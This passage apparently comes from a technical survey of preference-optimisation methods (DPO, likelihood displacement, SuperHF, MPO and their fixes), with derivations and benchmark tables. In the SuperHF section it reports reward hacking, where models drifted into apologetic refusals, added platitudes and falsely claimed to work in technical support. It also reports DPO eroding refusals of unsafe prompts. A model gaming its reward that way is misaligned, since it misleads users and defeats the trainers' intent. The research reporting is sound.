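
Some of the lost probability went to variants of the preferred token, such as "yes" in lower case or with a leading space. But when the preferred and dispreferred tokens were close in meaning, it often went to tokens that meant the opposite. The effect also appeared without the initial fine-tuning, and with IPO instead of DPO.

Falls in log-probability look more dramatic for whole responses because they add up over tokens. The fall of 11.90 that Mouiche and Bahi measured makes a preferred response about 150,000 times less probable. In a response of a hundred tokens, this cuts the probability of each token by an average of 11%. Mouiche and Bahi also scored responses unrelated to either member of the pair. The log-probability of these fell by 27.55, slightly more than that of the dispreferred responses, which DPO is meant to suppress.

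*Rethinking DPO* (2025) finds that the combined probability of the two responses in a pair, $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, declines steadily under DPO. The paper infers that similar responses probably decline as well, so that probability moves to text unlike anything in the training data. Others had attributed this drift to offline data, but *Rethinking DPO* attributes part of it to the form of the loss. The drift is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The two exact responses hold a tiny share of the total probability, and their decline alone could also reflect a shift to good paraphrases.

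### Why the preferred response goes down too

Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. A DPO step moves the parameters along $s_w-s_l$, so a small step produces the changes

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\;\propto\;\|s_w\|^2-s_w\!\cdot s_l,\qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\;\propto\;s_w\!\cdot s_l-\|s_l\|^2 .$$

*Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) both derive equations of this form. The dot product $s_w\cdot s_l$ measures how much raising the likelihood of one response also raises that of the other. It is usually positive, because the same parameters produce both responses, which answer the same prompt in the same language and often share whole phrases. Lowering the likelihood of the dispreferred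 response then also lowers that of the preferred one. If $s_w\cdot s_l$ is larger than $\|s_w\|^2$, this indirect decrease is larger than the direct increase in the preferred response's likelihood.

Suppose $s_w$ has length 1, $s_l$ has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8, so their dot product is 1.6. In units of the step size, the log-likelihood of the preferred response changes by $1-1.6=-0.6$ and that of the dispreferred response by $1.6-4=-2.4$. Both fall, but the margin between them grows by 1.8, so the loss decreases.

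For the preferred response's likelihood to fall, the two responses' gradients must be similar and the dispreferred response's gradient must be longer. If the gradients were identical, they would cancel and the model would not change. The dispreferred response's gradient tends to be longer when that response is improbable and the preferred one is probable, because the gradient of a softmax log-probability shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches one. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses before DPO, which is common practice, moves the model in that direction.

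The balance can change during a run. On Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, Jian and colleagues found that the expression for the preferred response started out positive and later turned negative, while the response's log-probability rose slowly and then declined. To first order, the change in log-probability is always at least as high for the preferred response as for the dispreferred one. Jian and colleagues state this for absolute probability, where it does not always hold. In the single-token experiment, Llama-3-8B's probability for the preferred "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, while its probability for "No" could fall by at most 0.01.

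Razin and colleagues traced the single-token case to the model's last layer. This layer compares a hidden vector, which represents the context, with one stored vector per token, and the dot products are the tokens' scores. DPO moves the hidden vector along the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's, so every token whose own vector points that way gains. As an illustration, suppose one coordinate encodes affirmation, with "Yes" at $+1$, "No" at $-1$ and "Never" at $-2$. "No" minus "Never" is $+1$. The step therefore raises the score of "Yes" by 1 and lowers that of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2. The margin between "No" and "Never" has grown, as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained most. (Training also adjusts the stored vectors, which favours "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.)

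For longer responses, they derived the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score,

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2,$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden vectors at all positions of the preferred and the dispreferred response. It has the same form as the condition for a falling likelihood, with hidden vectors in place of gradients. On two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, the score picked out the pairs that contributed most to displacement, and other measures of similarity did not. The derivation treats the hidden vectors as freely adjustable, which they aren't in a real network, so this empirical check carries much of the weight.

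### Where the probability goes

Ren and Sutherland described the destination in 2024 and called the phenomenon the squeezing effect: probability accumulates on outputs that were already likely, at the expense of almost everything else. The softmax produces a simple form of it. Take one position in a response and lower the log-probability of a token L by a gradient step of size $\eta$ on the scores. For every other token $i$,

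$$\Delta\log p_i=\eta\Big(p_i+p_L-\sum_j p_j^2\Big).$$

Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and L is the last. The sum of squares is 0.525, and subtracting L's probability gives 0.475, so another token gains only if its probability is above 0.475. The top token rises, and the two in the middle fall although no one labelled them as bad. The result is different when L is likely, as in the four-output example, where L had a probability of 0.4 and the same step raises all three other outputs.

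When both responses are single tokens, DPO's upward push on the preferred token cancels this side effect, and the preferred token would always become more likely if the scores could change independently. In longer responses, no upward push offsets the downward push on the dispreferred response after the two diverge, and shared parameters spread its effects to other text.

The danger therefore lies in pushing down responses that are already improbable. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses this to explain why DPO tends to work better on on-policy data, because responses just sampled from the policy are more likely to have fairly high probability. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images as well as text, also attributes the problem to "easy negatives", dispreferred responses that the model already scores low. Their loss is small, but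 the gradient from the dispreferred side can remain large and noisy. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that push-down updates quickly enlarge errors along the directions where the loss curves most sharply, and proposes an optimiser that penalises this curvature.

These explanations complement the one based on similarity. In the condition $s_w\cdot s_l>\|s_w\|^2$, similarity determines the angle between the gradients, and a low probability for the dispreferred response helps make its gradient long.

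Jian and colleagues observed squeezing on the question "11 × 12 = ?". They sampled 500 answers from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and chose five correct and five incorrect ones for DPO, leaving out the model's most probable answer, which was not a preferred one. Training made the correct answers more probable and the incorrect ones less probable, but it also raised the probability of the omitted answer. The experiment therefore shows misdirected probability without displacement, since the preferred answers did not become less probable.

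### When the fall does damage

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. A shift from one polite refusal to a differently worded one is benign. But when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs to refuse unsafe prompts, its refusal rate on the SORRY-Bench test set dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied.

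Generated text can also improve while the total log-probability of the preferred response falls. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens because the fall affects mainly a small number of tokens and leaves the model otherwise largely intact. They attribute both displacement and over-optimisation to a lack of normalisation in the rewards that DPO and similar losses imply. Their normalised versions often improve the trade-off between text quality and benchmark scores, but add one more setting to tune. A developer has to examine the model's new outputs to tell whether the fall is harmless or harmful, because the log-probability of the preferred response is the same in both cases.

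### Adding a maximum-likelihood term

The smallest repair adds supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w)}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big].$$

Two policies with the same margin now have different losses, and the one that keeps the preferred response more probable does better.

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan et al., 2024) contains the best-known ablation. They sampled several worked solutions to each maths problem, paired correct ones with incorrect ones, and trained on the pairs. The added term used the log-probability averaged over tokens. Llama-2-70B-chat began at 55.6% on GSM8K. One round of DPO raised this to 61.8%, and one round of DPO with the added term raised it to 73.1%. Fine-tuning on the preferred solutions before plain DPO gave only 60.3%, so the term has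 to be applied during preference training.

Meta added the likelihood term to DPO training for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives a coefficient of 0.2 and reports that the term preserved the desired formatting and kept the log-probability of preferred responses from falling. Meta also excluded formatting tokens from the DPO loss. These tokens appear in both the preferred and rejected responses, so the loss pushes their likelihood both up and down. The report links this conflict to repeated endings and responses that stop abruptly.

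The effect of the likelihood term's coefficient depends on whether the term uses the summed or the average log-probability. At $\beta=0.1$, the DPO update initially raises the log-probability of the preferred response with a weight of 0.05 and lowers that of the dispreferred response with the same weight. Adding the summed log-probability with a coefficient of 0.2 makes the upward weight five times the downward one. With the average over 200 tokens, the same coefficient increases the upward weight by only 2%.

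The added likelihood term can also raise the probability of the dispreferred response. In a pilot study for *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model, on only the preferred responses from Anthropic's dialogue data. The log-probabilities of the dispreferred responses rose along with those of the preferred ones, and sometimes ended up higher. The positive dot product explains this too, because a step along $s_w$ changes $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ by an amount proportional to $s_w\cdot s_l$. The same overlap lowers the preferred response's log-probability under DPO. Hong and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning needs a penalty for the dispreferred response. Their method, ORPO, adds one based on the ratio of the two responses' odds, and uses no reference model.

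In their refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that removing pairs with high CHES scores prevented the loss of refusals more effectively than adding the maximum-likelihood term. The term raises the likelihood of the preferred refusal, but lowering the likelihood of a very similar dispreferred refusal still counteracts this increase. Removing the pair avoids that conflict.

### How much upward force is enough

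Chen and colleagues turned the two opposite side effects into a test. Any loss on a preference pair moves the parameters along $d_w s_w-d_l s_l$, where $d_w$ is the upward force on the preferred response and $d_l$ the downward force on the dispreferred one. If $\phi$ is the angle between the two gradients and its cosine is positive, the preferred response holds or rises and the dispreferred one holds or falls exactly when

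$$\cos\phi\,\frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|}\;\le\;\frac{d_w}{d_l}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\cos\phi}\,\frac{\|s_l\|}{\|s_w\|}.$$

They call this interval the disentanglement band. Below it both responses fall, and above it both rise. The band narrows as the gradients become more similar. In the earlier example, with gradient lengths 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.8, it runs from 1.6 to 2.5. DPO's ratio is always 1, so both responses fall. A ratio of 2 raises the preferred response by 0.4 and lowers the dispreferred one by 0.8, and a ratio of 3 raises both.

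This makes it hard to choose a fixed coefficient for the maximum-likelihood term. DPO's two forces fade as the margin grows, but the added force stays constant. With the gradients of the example and a downward force of 0.05, the coefficient on the summed log-probability has to lie between 0.03 and 0.075. Once the downward force has faded to 0.005, the range is 0.003 to 0.0075, so a value that suited the start of training is then far too large. Chen and colleagues observed such an overshoot in CPO, a loss that combines a reference-free preference margin with a maximum-likelihood term. On Pythia-2.8B, CPO often reached or passed the upper edge of the band, and the two likelihoods could rise together.

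Their remedy, reward calibration, rescales the two forces during training to keep the ratio between them near $\|s_l\|/\|s_w\|$, the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale. They estimate the gradient lengths from the output layer and smooth the estimates over many steps. On Mistral-7B, reward calibration increased training time with a parameter-efficient method from about 11 to 11.4 hours.

The gains from calibration depend on how badly the original run went. On Mistral-7B, calibration raised DPO's average score across six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and maths from 24.26 to 36.44. But the uncalibrated model scored close to random guessing on two of the multiple-choice tests, so the comparison is with a failed run. On Qwen2.5-7B, where plain DPO worked, the average rose only from 44.80 to 45.28. Calibration also raised the Mistral-7B average for DDRO, a loss with a separate term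 for each response, from 16.53 to 36.34. Four losses that already averaged above 36 on Mistral-7B changed by at most 0.15 points. Chen and colleagues present the band as a local condition, and it predicts the direction of a small step for one pair, not the course of a whole run.

### Weakening the push on improbable responses

A loss can also enter the band by reducing $d_l$. Gradient-Gated DPO, the method of Mouiche and Bahi, does so only for dispreferred responses that have become improbable. It multiplies the log-ratio of the dispreferred response in the DPO loss by a gate

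$$g=\sigma\big(50\,(s-\tau)\big),$$

where $s$ is either the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities or their tenth percentile, and $\tau$ is a threshold. While $s$ is well above $\tau$, the gate is close to 1 and the loss is ordinary DPO. When $s$ drops below $\tau$, the gate weakens the downward push, and the ratio of upward to downward force becomes $1/g$. The gate also reduces the margin that the loss registers, so the upward force on the preferred response takes longer to fade.

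They compared it with other repairs on Pythia-410M and 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data. One of these, *DPO-Shift* (2025), multiplies the dispreferred log-ratio by the same factor, between 0 and 1, for every pair. Cal-DPO adds a term that pulls the implied rewards towards fixed targets. Extended fine-tuning, which Ren and Sutherland proposed, makes the dispreferred responses more probable before DPO begins. The table gives changes in log-probability relative to the fine-tuned model; the dispreferred column follows from the preferred change and the change in margin.

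| Method | Preferred | Dispreferred | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| Extended fine-tuning, then DPO | −12.20 | −21.06 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | −25.41 | −25.07 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 |
| Gradient-Gated DPO (geometric mean) | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |

Extended fine-tuning somewhat reduced the fall in likelihood for unrelated responses, consistent with the squeezing account, but not for preferred ones. The gate and Cal-DPO both reversed the fall, and their margins were a little over half of DPO's.

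Mouiche and Bahi credit the gate's success to its selectivity, but a weaker push overall may explain part of it. The version that uses the tenth percentile never reduces the push below 44% of its full strength, yet still raised the preferred responses by 1.30. A comparison with DPO-Shift at the same average strength would separate the two explanations.

### SLIME: a floor under rejected tokens

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, combine a maximum-likelihood term with a margin that has a stopping point and a penalty for making rejected tokens too improbable. Their loss has no reference model:

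$$\mathcal{L}=-\lambda_w\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\lambda_l\,\mathbb{E}_{t\in y_l}\Big[\mathrm{softplus}\big(-\log\pi_\theta(t)-\delta\big)^{p}\Big]+\lambda_d\max(0,\,m_h-\Delta)\,\sigma\big(-\kappa(\Delta-m_s)\big).$$

Here $t$ runs over the tokens of the dispreferred response, and softplus, $\log(1+e^u)$, is a smooth version of $\max(0,u)$. $\Delta$ is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two responses, averaged per token in their gradient analysis. The last term pushes down the likelihood of the dispreferred response. The sigmoid weakens this term as $\Delta$ passes the soft margin $m_s=1$, and the term disappears once $\Delta$ reaches the hard margin $m_h=1.5$.

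The middle term acts as a floor, to protect the grammar and partial reasoning that a rejected response often contains. With the published settings, which include $\delta=1.25$, it becomes noticeable when a rejected token's probability drops to around 29%, and increases steeply below that. Under the same settings, its upward push exceeds the strongest possible push from the margin term once the token's probability is below about 1.5%. The floor is the same for every token, whatever probability the fine-tuned model gave it. A token that was rare from the start, perhaps because it was a mistake, therefore becomes more probable, whereas an anchor to a reference model would keep its probability near the original value.

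Afanasyev and Iov tested SLIME on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback. One comparison method, SimPO, also needs no reference model and optimises the margin between average log-probabilities. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions whose answers another model grades out of ten, SLIME scored highest among the preference methods for all three models. On Gemma3-4B it scored 6.15, compared with 5.15 for DPO and 5.03 for SimPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions, SLIME's lead over DPO was within the error bars for two models (39.8 against 39.0, and 13.1 against 11.8), and DPO led on Llama3.2-3B, 11.1 to 9.7. SimPO fell to 0.7 on Gemma3-4B, compared with 7.6 for the fine-tuned model. Afanasyev and Iov interpret this drop as the unlearning of good responses.

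The ablations on Gemma3-4B support the maximum-likelihood term more than the floor. Removing the maximum-likelihood term lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, the largest drop from removing any part. Removing the floor lowered it to 5.74. But the full loss scored only 5.76 with $p = 2$ and 5.66 with $p = 3$, where $p$ is the exponent, so the benefit of the floor appears only near the chosen value of 2.5. That may be a narrow optimum or ordinary variation between runs.

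### Noise contrastive alignment and the evidence from speech

Noise contrastive alignment (NCA), which Huayu Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives each response its own term. With $r=\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for each response, the loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NCA}}=-\log\sigma(r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-r_l).$$

The upward force on $r_w$ is $\sigma(-r_w)-\tfrac12\sigma(r_w)$ and the downward force on $r_l$ is $\tfrac12\sigma(r_l)$. Both equal one quarter at the start, so NCA begins with the same ratio of 1 as DPO. As the dispreferred response becomes less likely, the force on it fades, but the force on the preferred response depends only on $r_w$. If the preferred response also becomes less likely, its upward force increases. That force reaches zero only at $r_w=\log 2$, where, with $\beta=0.1$, the response is 1,024 times as probable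 as under the reference model. NCA therefore gives the preferred response a finite target relative to the reference model, whereas DPO sets no such target for either response.

*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (Vu, Zhao and Wang, 2026) compares NCA with DPO on two speech generators, CosyVoice and GPT-SoVITS, which produce speech as a sequence of tokens. The preferred responses were expert speech, either human recordings or the output of a stronger synthesiser, Qwen3-TTS. The dispreferred responses came from the generator being trained. The error rate is the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong in the generated audio. The likelihood column gives the average change per token for the expert speech.

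| Generator and expert | Method | β | Change in expert likelihood | Word errors before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, recordings | DPO | 0.1 | −0.348 | 3.87% → 4.59% |
| | NCA | 0.1 | +0.033 | 3.87% → 3.76% |
| | DPO | 0.01 | −3.473 | 3.87% → 29.78% |
| | NCA | 0.01 | +0.061 | 3.87% → 3.67% |
| CosyVoice, synthetic | DPO | 0.1 | −0.318 | 3.87% → 3.27% |
| | NCA | 0.1 | +0.038 | 3.87% → 3.62% |
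| GPT-SoVITS, recordings | DPO | 0.1 | −0.685 | 9.50% → 18.12% |
| | NCA | 0.1 | +0.018 | 9.50% → 9.71% |

When recordings served as the expert, the method that preserved likelihood was far safer than DPO, especially at the weaker setting of $\beta$, where DPO's speech became barely intelligible. Both methods lowered the likelihood of the generator's own earlier output, so that drop alone did not distinguish the good runs from the bad.

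With the synthetic expert, CosyVoice improved more under DPO than under NCA, even though DPO cut the expert's likelihood by about as much as it had with recordings. On a second test set, DPO with this expert reduced CosyVoice's error rate from 4.27% to 2.60%, compared with 3.24% for NCA, although the voice resembled the target speaker slightly less. APO-zero, another loss with a separate term for each response, raised the likelihood of the recordings by 0.138 per token on GPT-SoVITS, but the error rate rose from 9.50% to 11.78%. Vu and colleagues therefore advise judging a run by the speech it produces and comparing it with the starting model.

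## Replacing the RL step or the KL estimate: SuperHF and Maximum Preference Optimization

Two early methods started from RLHF rather than DPO, and each replaced one troublesome part of it. SuperHF keeps the reward model and the fresh samples but replaces PPO with supervised fine-tuning. Maximum Preference Optimization (MPO) trains on stored pairs and replaces the reverse KL, which needs new samples from the policy, with a likelihood loss on stored text. Their experiments, on models of about 7 billion parameters, are now mainly of historical interest, but later work has used both ideas.

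### SuperHF: fine-tuning on the best of sixteen

Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, suspected that the reward model was the valuable part of RLHF and that PPO caused much of the instability. Their loop takes one prompt at a time:

1. Sample 16 responses from the current policy.
2. Score them with the reward model and keep the best one.
3. Take one gradient step on the loss below, then move to the next prompt with the updated policy.

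The default run repeats this for 2,048 prompts. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SuperHF}}=\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p\,\|\,\pi_\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),$$

where $\tilde p$ puts all its probability on the response that survived the filter. The first term is therefore just $-\log\pi_\theta$ of that response, a maximum-likelihood term. The second is a forward-KL anchor, which they compute at the level of tokens, with a default $\beta$ of 0.23. They trained only a small set of added weights, so switching these off recovered the reference model without a second copy in memory.

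SuperHF has no push-down term, because the fifteen discarded responses never enter the loss. Suppose the reward model scores W highest in the four-output example. At least one of 16 samples from the reference model is W 97% of the time, so the filter nearly always returns W. Averaged over many steps, the loop settles where the policy equals $(\tilde p+\beta r)/(1+\beta)$, with $r$ the reference distribution. At $\beta=0.23$ that gives W 85%, L 7.5%, A 5.6% and B 1.9%. Every output except W keeps 19% of its reference probability, whether it is bad or a decent runner-up, so L remains the most common of the three despite being the worst. With $\beta=0$ the same calculation puts all the probability on W.

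Mukobi and colleagues observed this kind of collapse when they left out the KL term. The policy reached the highest rewards but gave very similar replies to different prompts, as measured by METEOR, a text-overlap score from machine translation. Reward hacking in their models typically produced apologetic refusals, platitudes added to every answer and claims to work in technical support at a large company. At $\beta=0.35$, rewards were slightly lower, but the similarity between replies stayed close to the original model's. In a sweep of $\beta$ from 0 to 0.5, starting from an instruction-tuned model widened the range of settings that gave both high reward and varied replies.

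SuperHF's clearest advantage over PPO is that it is easier to tune. In hyperparameter sweeps of 100 runs, the loss exploded in 37% of the PPO runs and in none of the SuperHF runs. Reward rose over training in 15.0% of the PPO runs and 85.4% of the SuperHF runs. With the best settings for each method, however, the two varied about equally across 20 random seeds. The PPO sweep used a single open-source implementation from 2023, which the researchers had spent months adapting to their data.

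SuperHF earned clearly higher reward than PPO when both started from an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B, and only SuperHF improved on the raw LLaMA-7B. These scores came from a second reward model trained on different prompts. It tended to agree closely with the one used in training, so it offers little protection against flaws that both models share.

GPT-4, used as an outside judge, gave less consistent results. Among the eight models compared, the instruction-tuned SuperHF model had the highest rating. Both PPO models and the SuperHF model trained from raw LLaMA rated below the models they had started from. In the direct comparison between the instruction-tuned SuperHF and PPO models, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 55% of the time, but that figure is based on only about twenty judgements, because the 640 comparisons were spread over 28 pairings. The preferences were also circular: SuperHF beat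 Alpaca, Alpaca beat a model fine-tuned on preferred responses, and that model beat SuperHF.

SuperHF did better than PPO on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, the squared calibration error of the instruction-tuned model fell from 0.0081 to 0.0050 under SuperHF and rose to 0.0102 under PPO. However, a SuperHF run took about six times as long as a PPO run. Mukobi and colleagues attributed this to the extra sampling and expected a better implementation to narrow the gap.

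### From filtering to weighting

Keeping one response in sixteen amounts to giving it a weight of one and the others a weight of zero. A graded weight can aim at the exact optimum of RLHF. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, derive it as follows. The target is the reward-tilted distribution $\pi^*\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. Fitting the policy to it by minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ means maximising $\log\pi_\theta$ on samples from $\pi^*$. Nobody can sample from $\pi^*$ directly, but we can sample from the reference model and correct for the difference by importance sampling, which weights each sample by the ratio of the two distributions:

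$$\max_\theta\;\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big].$$

This is weighted supervised fine-tuning, and it needs no separate anchor because the samples already come from the reference model. Jiao and colleagues also connect it with filtering. If one draws $N$ responses from the reference model and picks one with probability proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$, the distribution of the chosen response approaches $\pi^*$ as $N$ grows. SuperHF always picks the top response, which corresponds to $\beta$ near zero, so it needs a separate anchor.

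A few samples can take almost all the weight. Suppose the rewards of the reference model's responses to a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The share of samples that effectively counts is then about $\exp(-1/\beta^2)$, which is 37% at $\beta=1$, 1.8% at $\beta=0.5$ and one in nine million at $\beta=0.25$. A finite set of stored samples therefore supports only a mild tilt towards high-reward responses. It also contains no good responses to learn from if the reference model never produced any.

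He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, a paper at the ICLR 2026 conference, reduce the problem by moving in smaller steps. Their objective penalises distance from two models, the initial policy $\pi_0$ and the current policy $\pi_t$:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[A(x,y)]-\beta\Big(\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_t)\Big).$$

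Here $A$, the advantage, is the reward of a response minus the average reward that the current policy earns on the prompt. The two penalties combine into one, with a reference proportional to $\pi_0^{\alpha}\pi_t^{1-\alpha}$, so the optimum is $\pi^*\propto\pi_0^{\alpha}\pi_t^{1-\alpha}\exp(A/\beta)$. Dividing this by $\pi_t$ gives the weight for a sample from the current policy. The resulting method, dual-regularized advantage regression (DAR), maximises

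$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\Big)^{\alpha}\exp\!\Big(\frac{A(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

and then repeats the process with the new policy. The first factor discounts responses that the policy has made much more probable than they were under the initial model. The second favours responses with above-average rewards.

He and colleagues argue that the moving reference lets the policy reach high-reward responses that a fixed reference would keep out of range. The formula suggests a more modest reading. Suppose every round reaches its optimum exactly. The process stops changing when

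$$\log\pi=\alpha\log\pi_0+(1-\alpha)\log\pi+\frac{r}{\beta}+\text{constant},$$

which gives $\pi\propto\pi_0\exp\big(r/(\alpha\beta)\big)$. This is the ordinary RLHF optimum with the smaller penalty $\alpha\beta$. With $\beta=1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the policy ends where RLHF with a penalty of 0.1 would end. But within each round a one-point lead in reward multiplies a sample's weight by 2.7, whereas going there in one step would multiply it by 22,000. On this reading, the second KL term mainly makes the same destination easier to reach.

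Their PPO experiment is consistent with that. They added both penalties to PPO, trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data, and had Qwen2-72B-Instruct judge responses to 1,000 test prompts. Ordinary PPO won 80.9% of comparisons with the initial model. Adding both penalties raised the win rate to 88.4%, and also keeping PPO's usual clipping of large updates raised it to 90.4%. The modified versions also earned more reward at the same KL distance from the initial model. He and colleagues report that DAR itself performs better than online RLHF and online preference methods.

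All the weights in these losses are positive, so neither weighted method has a term that directly lowers a response's probability. The loss still pushes the probability of a low-reward response up slightly, and that probability falls only because better responses are pushed up more. This avoids the runaway decreases that an unbounded negative term can cause, but a known bad response contributes almost nothing to the update.

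### Maximum Preference Optimization

MPO uses the dispreferred response and drops the reward model. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, start from the chance that the policy produces the preferred response, given that it produces one of the two:

$$q_\theta=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}=\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big).$$

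They treat the pair as a small reinforcement-learning problem with two actions. The policy picks $y_w$ with probability $q_\theta$ and $y_l$ otherwise, and earns a reward of 1 for agreeing with the annotator. A policy-gradient method would normally sample actions from the current policy. Here the stored data contain both actions for every pair, as if a coin toss had chosen between them. Importance sampling weights each action by its probability under the policy divided by one half, so the gradient is

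$$\tfrac12\cdot\frac{q_\theta}{1/2}\cdot1\cdot\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta+\tfrac12\cdot\frac{1-q_\theta}{1/2}\cdot0\cdot\nabla_\theta\log(1-q_\theta)=\nabla_\theta q_\theta.$$

The preference loss is therefore $-q_\theta$. The importance weight never exceeds 2 because there are only two actions, whereas importance weights over whole responses have no such limit.

The bounded loss also prevents an endless push on the dispreferred response, but it learns slowly. Its gradient is

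$$\nabla_\theta q_\theta=q_\theta(1-q_\theta)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big),$$

and the factor in front is close to zero when the policy is confidently right and also when it is confidently wrong. If the dispreferred response starts with a log-probability 10 higher than the preferred one, which is nothing unusual for responses of a few hundred tokens, the factor is 0.000045. DPO's factor for the same pair at the start of training is 0.05 at $\beta=0.1$.

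Jiang and colleagues found that DPO converged faster, and they propose starting with $-\log q_\theta$ instead of $-q_\theta$. Its gradient factor is $1-q_\theta$, which stays large for pairs that the policy orders wrongly. This is the DPO loss with $\beta=1$ and no reference model. If 60% of annotators prefer one response, $-\log q_\theta$ moves $q_\theta$ towards 0.6, whereas $-q_\theta$ moves it towards 1. Their algorithm can therefore switch to $-q_\theta$ later, once the policy orders most pairs correctly.

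Both versions depend only on the ratio between the two probabilities, so they leave the absolute level as open as DPO does. The full loss adds two likelihood terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MPO}}=-\mathbb{E}[q_\theta]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big].$$

The last term continues ordinary pre-training, as some versions of RLHF also do. The middle term replaces the KL penalty. To see what it measures, let $d$ be the distribution from which the stored responses come, and add and subtract $\log d$:

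$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim d}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim d}\big[\log d(y\mid x)\big]}_{\text{constant}}+\mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

The constant is the entropy of $d$. If the reference model generated the stored responses, then $d=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and the middle term equals the forward-KL anchor up to that constant.

In MPO, though, $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the dataset on which the reference model was fine-tuned, so the middle term pulls the policy towards that data rather than towards the reference model. The two match only to the extent that the reference model has learned to reproduce its training data. Where it has not, the term continues to train the policy on that data. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this risks overfitting the reference data, and they did not test different weights or mixtures.

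MPO needs neither a reward model nor a reference model in memory during training. A frozen copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Jiang and colleagues do not measure how much memory MPO saves. DPO can also avoid part of this memory use, because it needs the reference model only for log-probabilities of stored responses, which one can compute once before training.

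They tested MPO on Mistral-7B with Anthropic's dialogue preferences. MPO without the likelihood terms averaged 62.0% accuracy over a set of standard benchmarks, the same as DPO, compared with 59.1% for IPO and 58.3% for the fine-tuned model. To test the anchor, they first fine-tuned models on material unrelated to the preferences, either HellaSwag (common-sense sentence completion) or MetaMathQA (maths problems). They then trained the models on the dialogue preferences and measured how much of the earlier skill the models kept. The table gives accuracy in per cent; TruthfulQA tests resistance to common misconceptions and is closer to the subject of the preference data.

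| Fine-tuning data | Test | Before | DPO | IPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | HellaSwag | 84.1 | 80.1 | 81.7 | 86.1 |
| | TruthfulQA | 43.5 | 49.8 | 45.4 | 48.4 |
| MetaMathQA | GSM8K | 64.8 | 58.9 | 58.5 | 67.1 |
| | MATH | 17.0 | 12.9 | 12.2 | 16.0 |
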